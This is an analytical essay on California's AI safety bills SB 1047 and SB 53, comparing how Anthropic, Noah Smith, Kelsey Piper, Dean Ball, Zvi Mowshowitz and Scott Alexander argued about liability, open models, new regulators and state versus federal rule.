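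This is a serious weakness in Amodei's position. Deterrence works when the offender can pay for the damage, and few companies could pay for a mass-casualty attack. Cities inspect new buildings before anyone moves in because compensation after a collapse does little for the tenants, and even supporters of new housing rarely want to abolish fire inspections. The best reply is that building inspectors know what a safe staircase looks like, whereas in 2024 nobody knew how to judge an AI model's safety that well. But that reply gets weaker as tests of AI models improve, so someone who accepted Amodei's reasoning in 2024 could consistently favour tougher enforcement a few years later.

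### Anthropic's verdict on the amended bill

Amodei concluded on the podcast that the amended bill would do more good than harm. He had been more cautious a week earlier, in a letter to Newsom dated 21 August (Anthropic, 2024). There he called the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and wrote that its benefits now "likely" outweighed its costs, but that he was "not certain of this". Campus Technology's headline, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), is a fair description, though Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that the letter was not an endorsement.

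According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the letter, the bill's main benefits were that companies would have to be open with the public about safety and would have more reason to invest in reducing risk. Anthropic still feared overly broad enforcement and extensive reporting duties. It thought that the audits and the Government Operations Agency's remaining powers might bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement it had opposed. It also disliked the provisions on court orders and the requirement that operators of computing clusters identify large customers.

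By a simple count, Anthropic got more than half of what it asked for. After the amendments, thezvi checked each request in the July letter and found that the legislature had made three of the six major changes in full, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division, and had largely made two more. It refused the sixth, which was to drop the checks on customers of computing clusters. Of nine smaller requests, it granted five, partly granted three, and refused one that would have given developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident. Amodei could still call this "halfway" if he gave great weight to the enforcement powers that survived.

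Anthropic also wanted regulation that could adapt quickly because the technology was changing so fast. This was in tension with its campaign against the Frontier Model Division. Laws usually adapt because officials have the authority and knowledge to revise the rules, and the division was the body in the bill best placed to acquire both. Anthropic wanted to leave most of the adapting to the companies, which could rewrite their own plans as they learned more. Abundance writers who worry about procedure would probably like that arrangement, but those who want government to have more expertise of its own, as Klein does, would see it as a loss.

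Torenberg, Smith and Amodei also discussed the claim that the bill would drive AI companies out of California. OpenAI and Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state, had both raised the possibility. Amodei dismissed such threats as a negotiating tactic. His opinion deserves some weight because he ran a San Francisco company that would have had to comply, but he offered no evidence about what other companies would do. Newsom sounded more concerned about the state's position in his veto message a month later.

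A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53 with much less hesitation. The company wrote that the choice was between developing AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow", much the same lesson Klein drew from nuclear power. SB 53 gave Anthropic several things it had failed to get in 2024. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, and operators of computing clusters do not have to identify their customers. The law's whistleblower protections also exclude contractors, as Anthropic had asked in its July letter.

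But SB 53 also dropped the liability rule, and Amodei's argument on the podcast depended on companies being held responsible for catastrophes as well as writing their own plans. A listener who came to support SB 1047 for Amodei's reasons could therefore find SB 53 disappointing, even though Amodei's company preferred it. Anthropic had also asked that regulators be able to update the rules as AI advances, but the final law does not allow this.

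### What Smith himself has said about AI

None of this shows what Smith thought. In Video Highlight's summary, the exchange on SB 1047 begins with Elon Musk's endorsement of the bill three days earlier and a worry about "path dependency", the tendency of early decisions to limit later ones. One of the hosts probably raised both in a question to Amodei. An abundance writer would naturally worry about this, since a modest first law can create an office and a set of forms that later laws build on. CEQA grew in much this way, from a short statute into a large body of practice. But Torenberg may have asked the question, and hosts often raise objections they do not share. The summary gives no sign that Smith conceded or disputed any of Amodei's points, so Amodei's qualified approval of the bill cannot be attributed to Smith.

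Smith is easier to identify in the discussion of jobs. One speaker argued that people would keep valuable work even if AI became better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Computing power is limited, so its owners will use it where it earns most and leave the remaining tasks to people. Smith has made the same case in his newsletter, so the argument is very probably his. The speaker allowed that if data centres and farms competed for the same energy, food could become expensive and people could end up poorer. The outlook was much better if the scarce input was computing power, which people do not need to live. Neither of Wiener's bills addressed these abundance questions about what is scarce and who gets it.

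In a later podcast interview, Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, Smith doubted that AI was about to transform the economy. If people expected the economy to grow by 20 percent a year, he argued, they would want to borrow now against their future wealth, and real interest rates would soar. Rates had not soared, so he concluded that investors expected good growth but nothing like a "god machine". He thought land use and energy would keep clever software from raising physical output that fast. Klein gave a similar answer when Andy Mills asked him about the promises of AI companies. Smith still saw even modest AI as a chance to escape stagnation, because new ideas had been getting harder to find.

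A technology too weak to transform the economy can still be dangerous, so this is not an argument against AI safety laws. A cyberattack just large enough to fall under SB 1047 would be a disaster for the people affected, but its cost would be tiny compared with the American economy, and the prospect of one would not show up in interest rates. Terrorists also don't face the bottlenecks that slow growth, such as the need for planning permission.

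Smith does seem to worry about harm of that kind. Turpentine's *"Econ 102" with Noah Smith and Erik Torenberg* describes an episode he and Torenberg recorded in March 2026 at a technology and defence conference in Washington. They discussed the risk of bioterrorism arising from AI, why Smith was not worried about AI causing job losses, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the subject on which Thompson has been clearest. It is unclear whether Smith's fear of bioterrorism was new, because the surviving account of the 2024 episode does not separate his view of the dangers from his guest's.

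Fear of bioterrorism would give Smith a reason to care about both bills, but it would not determine which he preferred. He might want a state to be able to block a dangerous release, which only SB 1047 would have allowed. He might equally think that Washington should handle biological weapons, or that laboratories and companies that make DNA to order are easier to control than software. He also fits neither of Yglesias's camps very well. Like a normalizer, he doubts that AI is about to remake the economy, but he takes seriously one of the main dangers Wiener had in mind when he wrote SB 1047.

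## Kelsey Piper at Vox and The Argument

Kelsey Piper wrote directly about SB 1047 before the bill's outcome was known. She was then an AI reporter at Vox, and a year later she joined The Argument, a magazine with close ties to the abundance movement. Her articles are therefore better evidence of what a well-informed AI journalist thought in 2024 than of what abundance writers thought. But an abundance writer might have raised several of the objections she put to Wiener.

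### From Vox to *The Argument*

At Vox, Piper worked for Future Perfect, a section on large global problems. Jerusalem Demsas founded *The Argument* in 2025, and Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* named Piper among the staff writers Demsas had hired for the August launch. The Argument's *The Team* describes Piper as an Oakland-based reporter on AI, technology, science and politics. Demsas had written for Vox and then *The Atlantic*, and is known for her work on housing, including the book *On the Housing Crisis*.

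The magazine is openly sympathetic to abundance. The Revolving Door Project (2025), a watchdog group critical of the abundance movement, obtained an invitation to possible funders that called The Argument a "pro-abundance magazine". In her launch statement, Demsas listed abundance among the magazine's core subjects and defined it as housing, energy and infrastructure. Thompson and Yglesias are columnists there. But Demsas also promised to publish socialists, libertarians and conservatives, and wrote that she would not agree with all of them, so one contributor's opinion of an AI bill would not be the magazine's.

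### What Piper asked Wiener

Piper (2024) interviewed Wiener for Vox in July, when SB 1047 had passed the Senate but not the Assembly. She introduced him as a legislator whose housing and public safety bills had made him a favourite of the technology industry, which was now furious with him. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, had publicly condemned the bill. Piper put the critics' objections to Wiener one at a time, and he gave most of the answers, though she sometimes helped.

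Piper began with the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and asked who would decide what was unreasonable. Many people in Silicon Valley, she said, did not trust regulators to use their discretion fairly. That worry is almost the reverse of the abundance complaint made by Bagley and Klein, who think American law gives officials too little room for judgement and too many steps to follow.

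Wiener answered that the bill was "light-touch" and required no licence. Developers would have to run the safety tests they already claimed to be running or planning, and reduce any risk of catastrophe the tests revealed, though not to zero. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) noted that others were calling the bill "authoritarian". Wiener was right about licences, but he never said who would decide whether a risk was reasonable. In a dispute, a court would have decided after the Attorney General had sued.

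Piper also asked Wiener why he was spending time on AI when California had more pressing problems. He said he worked "incessantly" on housing, and listed his bills on car break-ins and stolen goods. She did not ask how someone who had spent years removing approvals for builders could justify new duties for AI companies. He came closest to that subject when he mentioned California's data privacy law, whose opponents had also predicted that it would destroy innovation. That example is a reason to distrust such predictions, but Wiener did not say what the privacy law had cost companies, so it is little help in estimating the cost of SB 1047.

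Wiener brought up the claim that companies would leave the state, and said the bill covered anyone who did business in California, so a developer that moved to Miami would gain nothing unless it gave up its Californian customers. Scott Aaronson similarly argued in *In Support of SB 1047* that nearly every leading AI company was either based in California or did a lot that was subject to its law. Aaronson is a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. The argument works well against the threat to move a headquarters, but less well against the fear that companies would stay and release less.

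Piper was friendliest to the bill when she discussed public opinion. She told Wiener that SB 1047 was "wildly popular everywhere except in Silicon Valley", and cited the lopsided Senate vote and a poll showing 77 percent of Californians in favour. She did not say who had paid for the poll or how it had described the bill. These details matter because most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 and were reacting to the pollster's summary.

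She then asked how a senator from San Francisco came to write a bill that so many people in the city hated. Wiener said it grew out of dinners and salons he held with AI researchers and start-up founders in early 2023. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, he published an outline that September and introduced the bill the following February. So he had consulted people in the industry from the start, though they may not have been typical of it.

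### Whether AI companies were already liable

Wiener's best answer was about liability. He told Piper that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, whereas under SB 1047 only the Attorney General could sue. Piper added that some critics seemed to misunderstand tort law, the law on compensation for harm. For example, they complained that the bill was like making engine manufacturers liable for car accidents. Wiener replied that engine manufacturers *are* liable if a negligent design contributes to a crash. He said he had made this argument to founders, investors and large companies and had never heard a rebuttal.

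In July 2024, a developer that had not yet harmed anyone had more to fear from SB 1047 than from existing law. The bill was narrower than tort law in who could sue and in the harms it targeted, but it let the state act sooner. Someone suing for negligence normally has to have been hurt first, whereas the July text allowed the Attorney General to sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe. The legislature removed that power in August, a change that Platformer listed among the industry's gains. The July text also required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, a stricter standard than the reasonable care that later replaced it.

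The Nation (2024) reported on 15 August that Wiener was positive about most of Anthropic's proposals but reluctant to entirely give up the power to enforce the bill before harm occurred. The amendments passed that day removed much of this power, which made his answer to Piper much more accurate than when he gave it.

Existing law was also less settled than Wiener suggested. He told Piper that most product liability is strict, meaning that the injured person need not prove negligence, and that he had rejected strict liability for AI. But he then said that the manufacturer of an engine, which is also a product, would be liable only if someone proved negligence. Both statements can be defended, since courts are usually stricter about manufacturing faults than about designs. Software is a harder case than either, and it was unclear how courts would treat an AI model.

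Vox's *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature*, an explainer that is probably also Piper's, opens by treating the reach of existing liability law as an open question, though Piper had let Wiener present it as settled. Its first example is a carmaker that sells an unusually dangerous car without testing it and will probably have to pay damages if people die. Its second is a search engine, which American law largely shields from liability for what users find. If courts treated chatbots the same way, the existing liability that Wiener called "profoundly broader" might be quite narrow, and SB 1047 would then have added a great deal.

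Some lawyers thought the bill required too little of developers. A commentary published by LawAI, a research institute on AI law, argued that California should make developers of frontier models strictly liable, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems highly reliable. On this view, a company should pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution, since it chose to release something it could not fully control. Wiener's description of his bill as moderate is fair when the bill is compared with that proposal.

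Piper's article on the bill made the liability provisions sound milder than they were. She wrote that companies that neglected their safety duties would be liable if a model led to a mass casualty event or to more than $500 million of damage. Those thresholds defined "critical harm," the disasters that developers had to guard against. But under the final text, a violation that caused one death or some property damage could have been enough for the state to seek a penalty.

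If a developer had ignored its own safety and security protocol and its model had then contributed to a fatal car crash, the Attorney General could have argued that the violation caused the death and asked for a civil penalty. A judge might have dismissed the case because a car crash has little to do with the catastrophes the protocol was meant to prevent. But the text did not clearly rule out such a claim, and a company's lawyers would have noticed that.

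A reader called Neil raised a different worry in the comments on Aaronson's post. He expected developers to file nearly identical safety plans, because a company accused of carelessness can best defend itself by showing that it did what everyone else did. Any flaw in the shared plan would then affect every company. Amodei, by contrast, had expected the same kind of rule to make companies compete to have the best plan. Neil's prediction seems likelier while nobody can tell which tests work, since a developer that tries something unusual takes a legal risk and cannot prove that its method is better. His worry also resembles the usual abundance complaint that people complete a procedure to protect themselves and forget its purpose.

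### Open models and start-ups

Piper pressed Wiener hardest on Llama, a family of models that Meta lets others download and modify. She agreed that nobody would want a truly dangerous model released, but asked whether fear of liability would make Meta far too cautious. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains why this mattered to start-ups, many of which build on such models because they cannot afford to train their own. SB 1047 would have placed few direct duties on start-ups, since hardly any spent $100 million on a model, so they worried more about losing access to free models.

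An abundance writer should take that worry seriously, because it concerns something useful becoming scarcer. Wiener replied that he had amended the bill in direct response to open-source developers, so that they would not have to shut down copies no longer in their possession. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* described the shutdown rule in the same way, and added that outsiders could retrain a released model however they liked without running any tests. Another amendment would make someone who changed a model enough responsible for the result, instead of the original developer.

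These amendments helped, but they did not fully resolve Piper's objection. Meta would still have had to consider copies that others had changed only slightly. This had been part of the bill from early on. In an April version described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer could declare a model safe only after allowing for changes that others might make to it. In the late version, thezvi recorded, the safety and security protocol still had to address risks from modified models.

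Nick Moran, another of Aaronson's readers, thought no developer could do this even in principle. He pointed out that the $10 million limit added in August applied only to fine-tuning. The bill had no such limit for combining a model with other software, so a developer might be held responsible for a combination that did not exist when it released the model. He concluded that SB 1047 effectively outlawed publishing a covered model's weights, the numbers needed to run and alter it.

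Aaronson replied that the bill would be nearly worthless without these rules. He imagined a company that finds in testing that its model could help someone start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals with a day of computing, and a third uses the result to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the company shared the blame if it had understood what would happen, and he was happy for the law to stop it from publishing the weights.

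This answer is franker than the one Wiener gave Piper, because it includes the admission that SB 1047 was meant to prevent some open releases. Moran's conclusion still seems too strong. The final bill required reasonable care, and a court applying that standard would not expect a company to foresee every program that someone might attach to its model. But Piper had asked about caution, and a company can be cautious about a lawsuit it would probably win. Since the law would have been untested and Llama was free to download, Meta might well have decided that the next release was not worth the legal risk.

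### Did Piper endorse SB 1047?

In the July interview, Piper did not tell her readers to support the bill, but she was fairly clearly sympathetic to it. She described some of the objections as misunderstandings, and she told Wiener that as a reporter she struggled to convey to people outside San Francisco how much was at stake with AI. Someone who believes that will be more patient with an imperfect safety law. She was also fair to the bill's opponents, and her question about Llama was better than the answer she got.

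Aaronson recommended two Vox articles, one by Piper and one she wrote with Sigal Samuel and Dylan Matthews, as guides to what the bill did and the arguments for and against it. He did not list her among the bill's backers. It is reasonable to guess that she favoured the bill, but wrong to count her as having endorsed it.

### Piper, Demsas and *The Argument* on SB 53

*The Argument* was about six weeks old when Newsom signed SB 53, so its writers had time to comment on the bill before and after the signing. Two searches for a verdict from Piper, Demsas or the magazine had found nothing by early October 2026. The searches did not cover the magazine's own archive, where a column on the law would most likely be, so a verdict may exist. Before the signing, Vox published an explainer by Shayna Korol, not Piper, that presented SB 53 as an effort to regulate AI before the technology outpaced oversight.

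Piper's work on SB 1047 is only weak evidence of what she would think of its successor, SB 53. The newer bill largely removes the problem she raised about Llama, because it has neither a ban on release nor a liability rule. Whether she would want a liability rule depends on which of her two comparisons she finds more convincing. Injured people can already sue if AI models are like cars, but they may have no case if chatbots are like search engines, and SB 53 doesn't give them one.

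Demsas's view is harder to guess. She writes about local opposition to new housing, among other subjects, which would make her alert to rules that let a few people block something useful. SB 53 has no such rule, since neither neighbours nor competitors can use it to delay a model. She has also written about federalism, and might care more about whether a single state should regulate a national industry.

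It is unclear whether Piper has ever explained how looser rules for builders fit with binding rules for AI developers. She could draw on Wiener's statement in July 2024 that his bill required no permit, the subject of most fights over apartment blocks, and dealt only with catastrophes, which those fights hardly ever involve.

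## Why Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 and Zvi Mowshowitz supported it

Dean Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz publicly argued about SB 1047 from February 2024 until after the veto, often answering each other by name. Both distrust regulators and want faster growth. Ball thought the bill would severely restrict AI development, while Mowshowitz thought it was the mildest safety law the industry could expect. They came closer than Piper and Wiener did in their interview to asking whether someone who wants fewer rules for builders can accept new ones for AI developers.

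### Common ground on building

Ball published his first article on SB 1047, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the week Wiener introduced the bill. In it, he mentioned that he liked Wiener for his pro-housing stance. A reader complained in the comments that Wiener instinctively favoured regulation despite what it had done to the housing market.

Ball made a similar argument himself a week later, in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He wrote that America has plenty of inventive people and firms, but that outside software they find it too hard to try new ideas in the market. He hoped that AI would help to revive construction, manufacturing and chemical production, so a law that slowed AI could do damage far beyond the technology industry. He still favoured reporting requirements for frontier models, and safety and reliability standards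 for models in particular industries.

The evidence about Mowshowitz is thinner. He founded Balsa Research, which campaigns on housing, but the searches did not cover that work, so it is unclear how much campaigning he has done himself. Ball believed that Mowshowitz largely agreed with him about housing and nuclear regulation. This is an opponent's guess, though Mowshowitz's own writing supports the nuclear part. In *Guide to SB 1047*, he complained that nuclear regulation requires plants to be as safe as they can reasonably be, without weighing the benefits against the costs. He also welcomed the removal of a clause that would have required sellers of computing power to charge uniform, public prices. Both men can fairly claim to share the abundance movement's dislike of rules that ignore costs.

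### Precaution before training

The February text called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training a covered model. They could do so if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, the ability to cause mass casualties or a comparable disaster. Ball called this the precautionary principle, under which a new product stays off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. He wrote that SB 1047 applied the principle even earlier, before the product existed.

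Ball thought no honest developer could meet the bill's test, and he used GPT-4 to show why. Writing in broken English, he posed as the IT director of a wastewater plant who needed every employee to reset their password. The model wrote a polished email that a hacker could have sent to the staff. Ball argued that whether such an email leads to a disaster depends mostly on the plant's own security, which the developer knows nothing about, and that Apple likewise cannot promise that nobody will commit a crime with a MacBook.

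Mowshowitz replied that Ball had misread the bill, because a developer who could not certify a model in advance could still train it, test it and certify it afterwards. Ball answered by quoting the requirements such a developer had to meet before training began, including securing the model against theft, building a way to shut it down and following official and expert guidance. The bill also barred the developer from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. Even Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, said this rule needed clarifying, since a company can't test a model before it exists.

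Ball was right that SB 1047's duties began before training. But most of them were precautions a developer could take before going ahead with training, and his estimate of how long they would take, "months (years?)", was only a guess.

Ball's argument about perjury was weaker. Developers had to certify safety under penalty of perjury, and Ball wrote that anyone who turned out to be wrong would be guilty of a felony, with up to four years in prison. But perjury usually means knowingly lying, as Ball acknowledged, which an honest mistake about a model is not. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that he signs medical leave forms under the same penalty and does not go to jail when a diagnosis is wrong.

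Their other early disagreement was about who would have to comply. The February text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model that performed about as well. Ball expected the bill to cover start-ups soon, because developers of open models kept matching older systems with much smaller models. Mowshowitz replied that no existing open model qualified, and that only companies such as Meta and Mistral had reason to worry. Ball thought this supported his point, because Mistral was a French start-up less than a year old, with probably fewer than 50 employees.

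Wiener eventually settled the matter with the $100 million threshold. According to Mowshowitz, critics hated the performance test, and when the bill's drafters proposed letting officials adjust the threshold, critics predicted that officials would lower it. Only a fixed sum in the statute satisfied people who did not trust the state with discretion. Bagley would recognise the trade-off, because American law often limits officials' discretion for the same reason and then adapts badly.

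These disputes rested on a disagreement about how to read a law. Mowshowitz accused critics of assuming that the state enforces every statute to the letter, and said that if it did, everyone would be in jail within a week. Ball replied that anyone who had tried to build a nuclear power plant knew how literally officials could apply a rule. If officials did use discretion, he asked, which ones would use it, and under what political pressures? He added that even a company that won in court might go bankrupt first. Ball's argument is stronger, at least for abundance writers, who have spent years describing modest laws that became stricter in practice. But his concern about literal enforcement does not excuse leaving out a law's limits, as he did when he discussed perjury.

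### Open models and missing standards

Ball's claim that SB 1047 would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models" was too broad, and he soon narrowed it to new foundation models, the large general models that others adapt. The bill required developers without a positive safety determination to stop people from using a model, or an altered version of it, to cause a critical harm, which no developer can guarantee when anyone can download and retrain the model.

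Mowshowitz mostly accepted the consequence. He pointed out that the final bill held a developer responsible only if it had failed to take reasonable care and that failure had caused or materially enabled a disaster that people could not have brought about by other means. If Meta could not release a model without taking that risk, he thought it should find a new business model. He also responded to the common complaint that everything in the bill was already illegal. If so, he argued, the bill could not threaten open models, because negligent releases were already unlawful. If it did threaten them, their developers must have been planning to be negligent.

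The dilemma is too simple because a careful developer can still fear a lawsuit, as Piper's question about Llama implied. Mowshowitz himself said that the bill would make suits easier to bring. Ball thought the bill left open models in "a kind of purgatory" and wished its supporters would say so, and by August 2024 Mowshowitz was saying something close to that.

It was harder to answer Ball's objection that the bill required developers to follow safety standards nobody had written yet. The February version referred developers to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the state, recognised experts and standards bodies, and Ball doubted that all of these would agree. Amodei also thought the science was immature, but he concluded that companies should write their own plans, while Ball concluded that the legislature should wait.

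Mowshowitz defended the vague duty of care, arguing that courts already decide many cases by asking what a reasonable person would have done. He could think of only a few alternatives. The government could write a checklist, which companies might game, it could test models itself, or it could make developers pay for all harm, however careful they had been. Ball would have liked none of these. Still, the developer of the first model able to help with a bioweapon would have had few examples of how to meet such a duty, whereas a building contractor can usually look up how others in the trade have met theirs.

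### Whether a new regulator looks for more to regulate

Ball made his fullest political case against the bill in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, which he wrote while the bill still included the Frontier Model Division. The division would have collected certifications and issued guidance, according to a Carnegie Endowment summary (2024). Ball asked readers to imagine working there.

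Ball assumed that over the next 10 to 20 years AI would threaten the livelihoods of powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups would pressure regulators. He also expected the original job of SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division to be narrow. If someone used a model to attack a water plant, the FBI would investigate and the Attorney General would sue, leaving the division with less to do than its founders expected. If no such attack came, its staff would do little except file paperwork, since they could not approve or reject models. He thought staff in that position would want to prove the new agency's worth.

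Ball then supposed that parents began teaching their children at home with AI. State schools would lose pupils, some teachers would lose their jobs, and their unions would complain to legislators. The division would have no authority over home schooling, but it would hold safety certifications for the models parents used. Under pressure, its staff might reread a certification, decide that the developer's assurances fell short, and send a stern letter. A subpoena or lawsuit might follow. Grateful legislators could give the division more staff and wider powers the next year. The bill then set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, so the division could also lower their computing threshold until it covered almost any AI tutor.

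A reply under the Hyperdimensional essay, probably by Ball, proposed leaving narrow interventions to the Attorney General or other law enforcers. A similar change came in August, when most of the division's paperwork was reassigned to the Attorney General.

Tyler Cowen, the economist who later interviewed Klein, had linked to Ball's first article from his blog, *Marginal Revolution*. According to Mowshowitz, Cowen also shared Ball's worry that new regulators would go looking for things to regulate. Two searches did not find Cowen's own statement, so it is unclear whether he had the same chain of events in mind or a more general point about bureaucracy.

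Mowshowitz conceded that agencies sometimes expand like this, but he had still wanted the division because he thought the government badly needed people who understood frontier models. After the legislature removed it, he called the objection moot. One of his readers asked why anyone would prefer a government that was "going blind", and Klein would probably have asked the same. Ball was making the abundance argument against procedural growth, while Mowshowitz was making the one for a more capable state.

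Ball's essay is the best abundance argument against SB 1047, because it explains how a law that imposes little burden in its first year could block something useful in its tenth, and who would want that. But his story is hypothetical, and he gave no example of a real agency that had grown this way. The story also doesn't depend much on the division, since a teachers' union strong enough to make a small office serve its purposes could ask the legislature directly for a law against AI tutors. One of Ball's readers argued that if a scandal broke and no agency existed, politicians would pass a new law in a panic, and it would probably be broader than SB 1047.

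### Why California, and why so soon

In August 2024, Ball discussed the amended bill with Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored it, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Ball said that the European Union and California had both discovered they could regulate technology for much of the world. Under SB 1047, a Texan developer with Californian customers would have to obey rules that no Texan had voted for. He feared that disputes over such rules could contribute to the break-up of the country. He and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had already proposed a federal law to stop states from regulating AI models.

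Mowshowitz also disliked California acting as if it were the federal government, and he agreed that a federal law would be better. He accepted a state law because he despaired of Congress passing anything similar soon. If Congress did pass a law, it would replace California's. Like Klein, he also expected that a catastrophe would lead to a much harsher law than SB 1047.

Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed about SB 1047 partly because they disagreed about how quickly AI would become dangerous. Ball thought public policy should respond to known facts, not guesses about a technology whose future was so uncertain. Mowshowitz replied that AI was improving exponentially, and that people can only respond to an exponential too early or too late. He wanted the state to start with transparency because otherwise nobody outside the companies could tell whether it was acting too early or too late.

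Ball wrote that if models became dangerous enough, the amended bill would be among the gentlest ways to deal with them. On the podcast, he called the likely pace of AI progress "the fundamental question" for him. He said he was undecided about it and had not seen enough evidence to justify such a break with how America had always treated software.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, gave a similar account of the disagreement. The first good reason he listed for opposing it was not believing that future models could cause catastrophes. Yglesias's theory that people's expectations about AI shape their politics on it therefore fits these two well. Their similar views on housing did little to bring them together on SB 1047. But the theory doesn't fully explain their disagreement, because Ball could have become convinced of the danger and still wanted the federal government, rather than California,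 to deal with it.

### How Scott Alexander came to support the bill

Alexander writes about many subjects besides abundance, but he credits Wiener with championing new housing. He was sceptical of SB 1047 at first because he had little faith in California's legislature and had read on Twitter that the bill would ban open models, or perhaps all AI. He changed his mind after reading Mowshowitz's analysis and checking it against the bill's text.

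Alexander sorted the objections into "dumb" ones and a fairly long list of reasonable ones. He agreed that the early text was vague about benchmarks and about what counted as an AI committing a cyberattack. He accepted that the bill might one day stop companies from releasing the most capable open models, though he was inclined to welcome that if those models could help to build nuclear weapons. Compliance costs did not worry him, because he estimated that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a next-generation model.

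The objection Alexander found hardest was similar to Ball's. He had recently reviewed a book by Richard Hanania, which argues that courts and officials gradually made the Civil Rights Act much stronger than intended. Alexander thought SB 1047 could likewise be excellent or terrible, depending on who interpreted it. His only answer was that the bill was better written than most laws. Astral Codex Ten readers could also bet against him if they thought the bill would drive AI companies out of California, stop Meta from releasing open models in the near term, or force companies to spend much more on compliance.

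Alexander's change of mind is less striking given that he had worried about AI for years. In his account of the campaign, published on Astral Codex Ten after the veto, he called the bill's supporters "our side" and said that a former girlfriend of his had explained the dangers of AI to Wiener before Wiener wrote the bill. He was suspicious of Sacramento, but his belief that AI was dangerous was stronger. Someone who shared his suspicion but not that belief might have read the same text and settled on Hanania's argument.

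### Which objections survived August

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that his main criticisms had hardly changed, and at the end he again called the bill "California's effort to strangle AI." But on the podcast the same month, he said the bill was "very much improved" and that the legislature was considering worse ones. He cited AB 2930, which he said would have made an electrician study an algorithm's impact before using AI to write bids.

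The verdict on the podcast was fairer, because the legislature had removed most of the danger to start-ups by dropping the perjury clause and setting minimum costs for both new and fine-tuned models in the bill itself. It had also moved the required tests from before training to before release. The bill still required developers to have a safety plan when training began, but it no longer required them to rule out dangers in a model they had not yet built.

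Ball claimed that the Frontier Model Division survived "in all but name" as the Board of Frontier Models. This was an exaggeration, but he was right that the board's guidance could matter without being binding. Calvin agreed on the podcast that the state's guidelines would help define reasonable care, so a developer who ignored them would be taking a risk in court. Ball also gave an example of how officials could abuse the binding rules for auditors. They could require every auditor to examine how people used a model, which the developer of an open model cannot know.

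He also doubted that the Government Operations Agency was up to the job. He had recently learned from Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about how governments use technology, that the agency mainly provided services such as IT and personnel to the rest of the state. He thought it might respond to its new duties with long memos telling companies to think about safety. Companies would do what the memos listed, everyone would relax, and then something terrible would happen that the memos hadn't covered. This is a clear example of the abundance complaint about procedure, and the amendments made it stronger, because the bill's opponents had removed the one office that might have hired experts and its work had gone to people who were less likely to understand it.

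Ball's complaint about vague standards was partly right. He wrote that the bill's definition of critical harm included giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on infrastructure, and that users could trick almost any model into giving them. He left out the bill's high threshold for damage and its exception for information available elsewhere. But he was right that nobody could predict how a court would treat the first case.

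To make the law more predictable, he would have let the quality of a company's safety plan largely decide whether it was liable. The final bill required courts to consider many other factors too. His version would have given companies more certainty, but it would also have made liability depend more on a document and less on how the company behaved, which is odd given his criticism of paperwork.

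The August amendments weakened Ball's objection about open models the least. The bill would still have required a developer to take reasonable care over versions of its model that others might make, and Ball asked what would happen if the safest design also made the model worse. The reasonable care standard does allow a court to weigh such trade-offs, so the bill addressed them more than he claimed. But the developer would also have had to assess the remaining danger each year in a signed statement to the Attorney General. Ball thought that for an open model, this statement amounted to a confession that the state could use later.

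In August, Ball raised one new problem. Safety tests for biological or nuclear risks might involve classified information, and he feared the bill would force companies to show it to California. An exemption for work under federal contracts covered some of this information, though perhaps not all of it. Ball also believed that the federal government should be in charge, and no state amendment could have resolved that objection.

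Mowshowitz admitted that the audits were the one requirement a critic could reasonably call a real extra cost. He cited a prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of an audit being available for under $500,000, or half a percent of the cheapest covered model's training cost. Few people had traded in that market, so the figure is rough, but an audit could have cost several times more without threatening a company that spends $100 million on a model.

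### After the veto

Ball thought Newsom was wise to veto the bill because it tried to do too much at once. But in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto, he warned that Newsom's reasoning pointed towards "use-based" regulation, meaning separate rules for each thing people do with AI. Companies that wanted state contracts already had to document every use of generative AI, and Ball imagined a country in which people filed a form each time they did something new with a computer.

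Mowshowitz agreed with almost all of this warning. He had spent months telling opponents of SB 1047 that they would get something worse, and he now predicted an ever-growing list of requirements and prohibitions for AI, similar to the European Union's AI Act. He expected such rules to burden small firms and universities, which SB 1047 had left alone, and to do little to prevent catastrophe, since a terrorist would ignore them. He seemed to share Ball's view of the harm that regulating ordinary uses of AI would do.

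He also looked for evidence of the bill's economic cost. On 17 September 2024, after Newsom spoke of the bill's "chilling effect", its chances of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. The share prices of Nvidia and the big AI companies did not jump that day, or on the first trading day after the veto. This is fair evidence against Ball's early claim that the bill could end American leadership in AI. It is much weaker evidence about the bill's effect on open models, because a gradual loss of free models might cost start-ups a lot without affecting Nvidia's share price.

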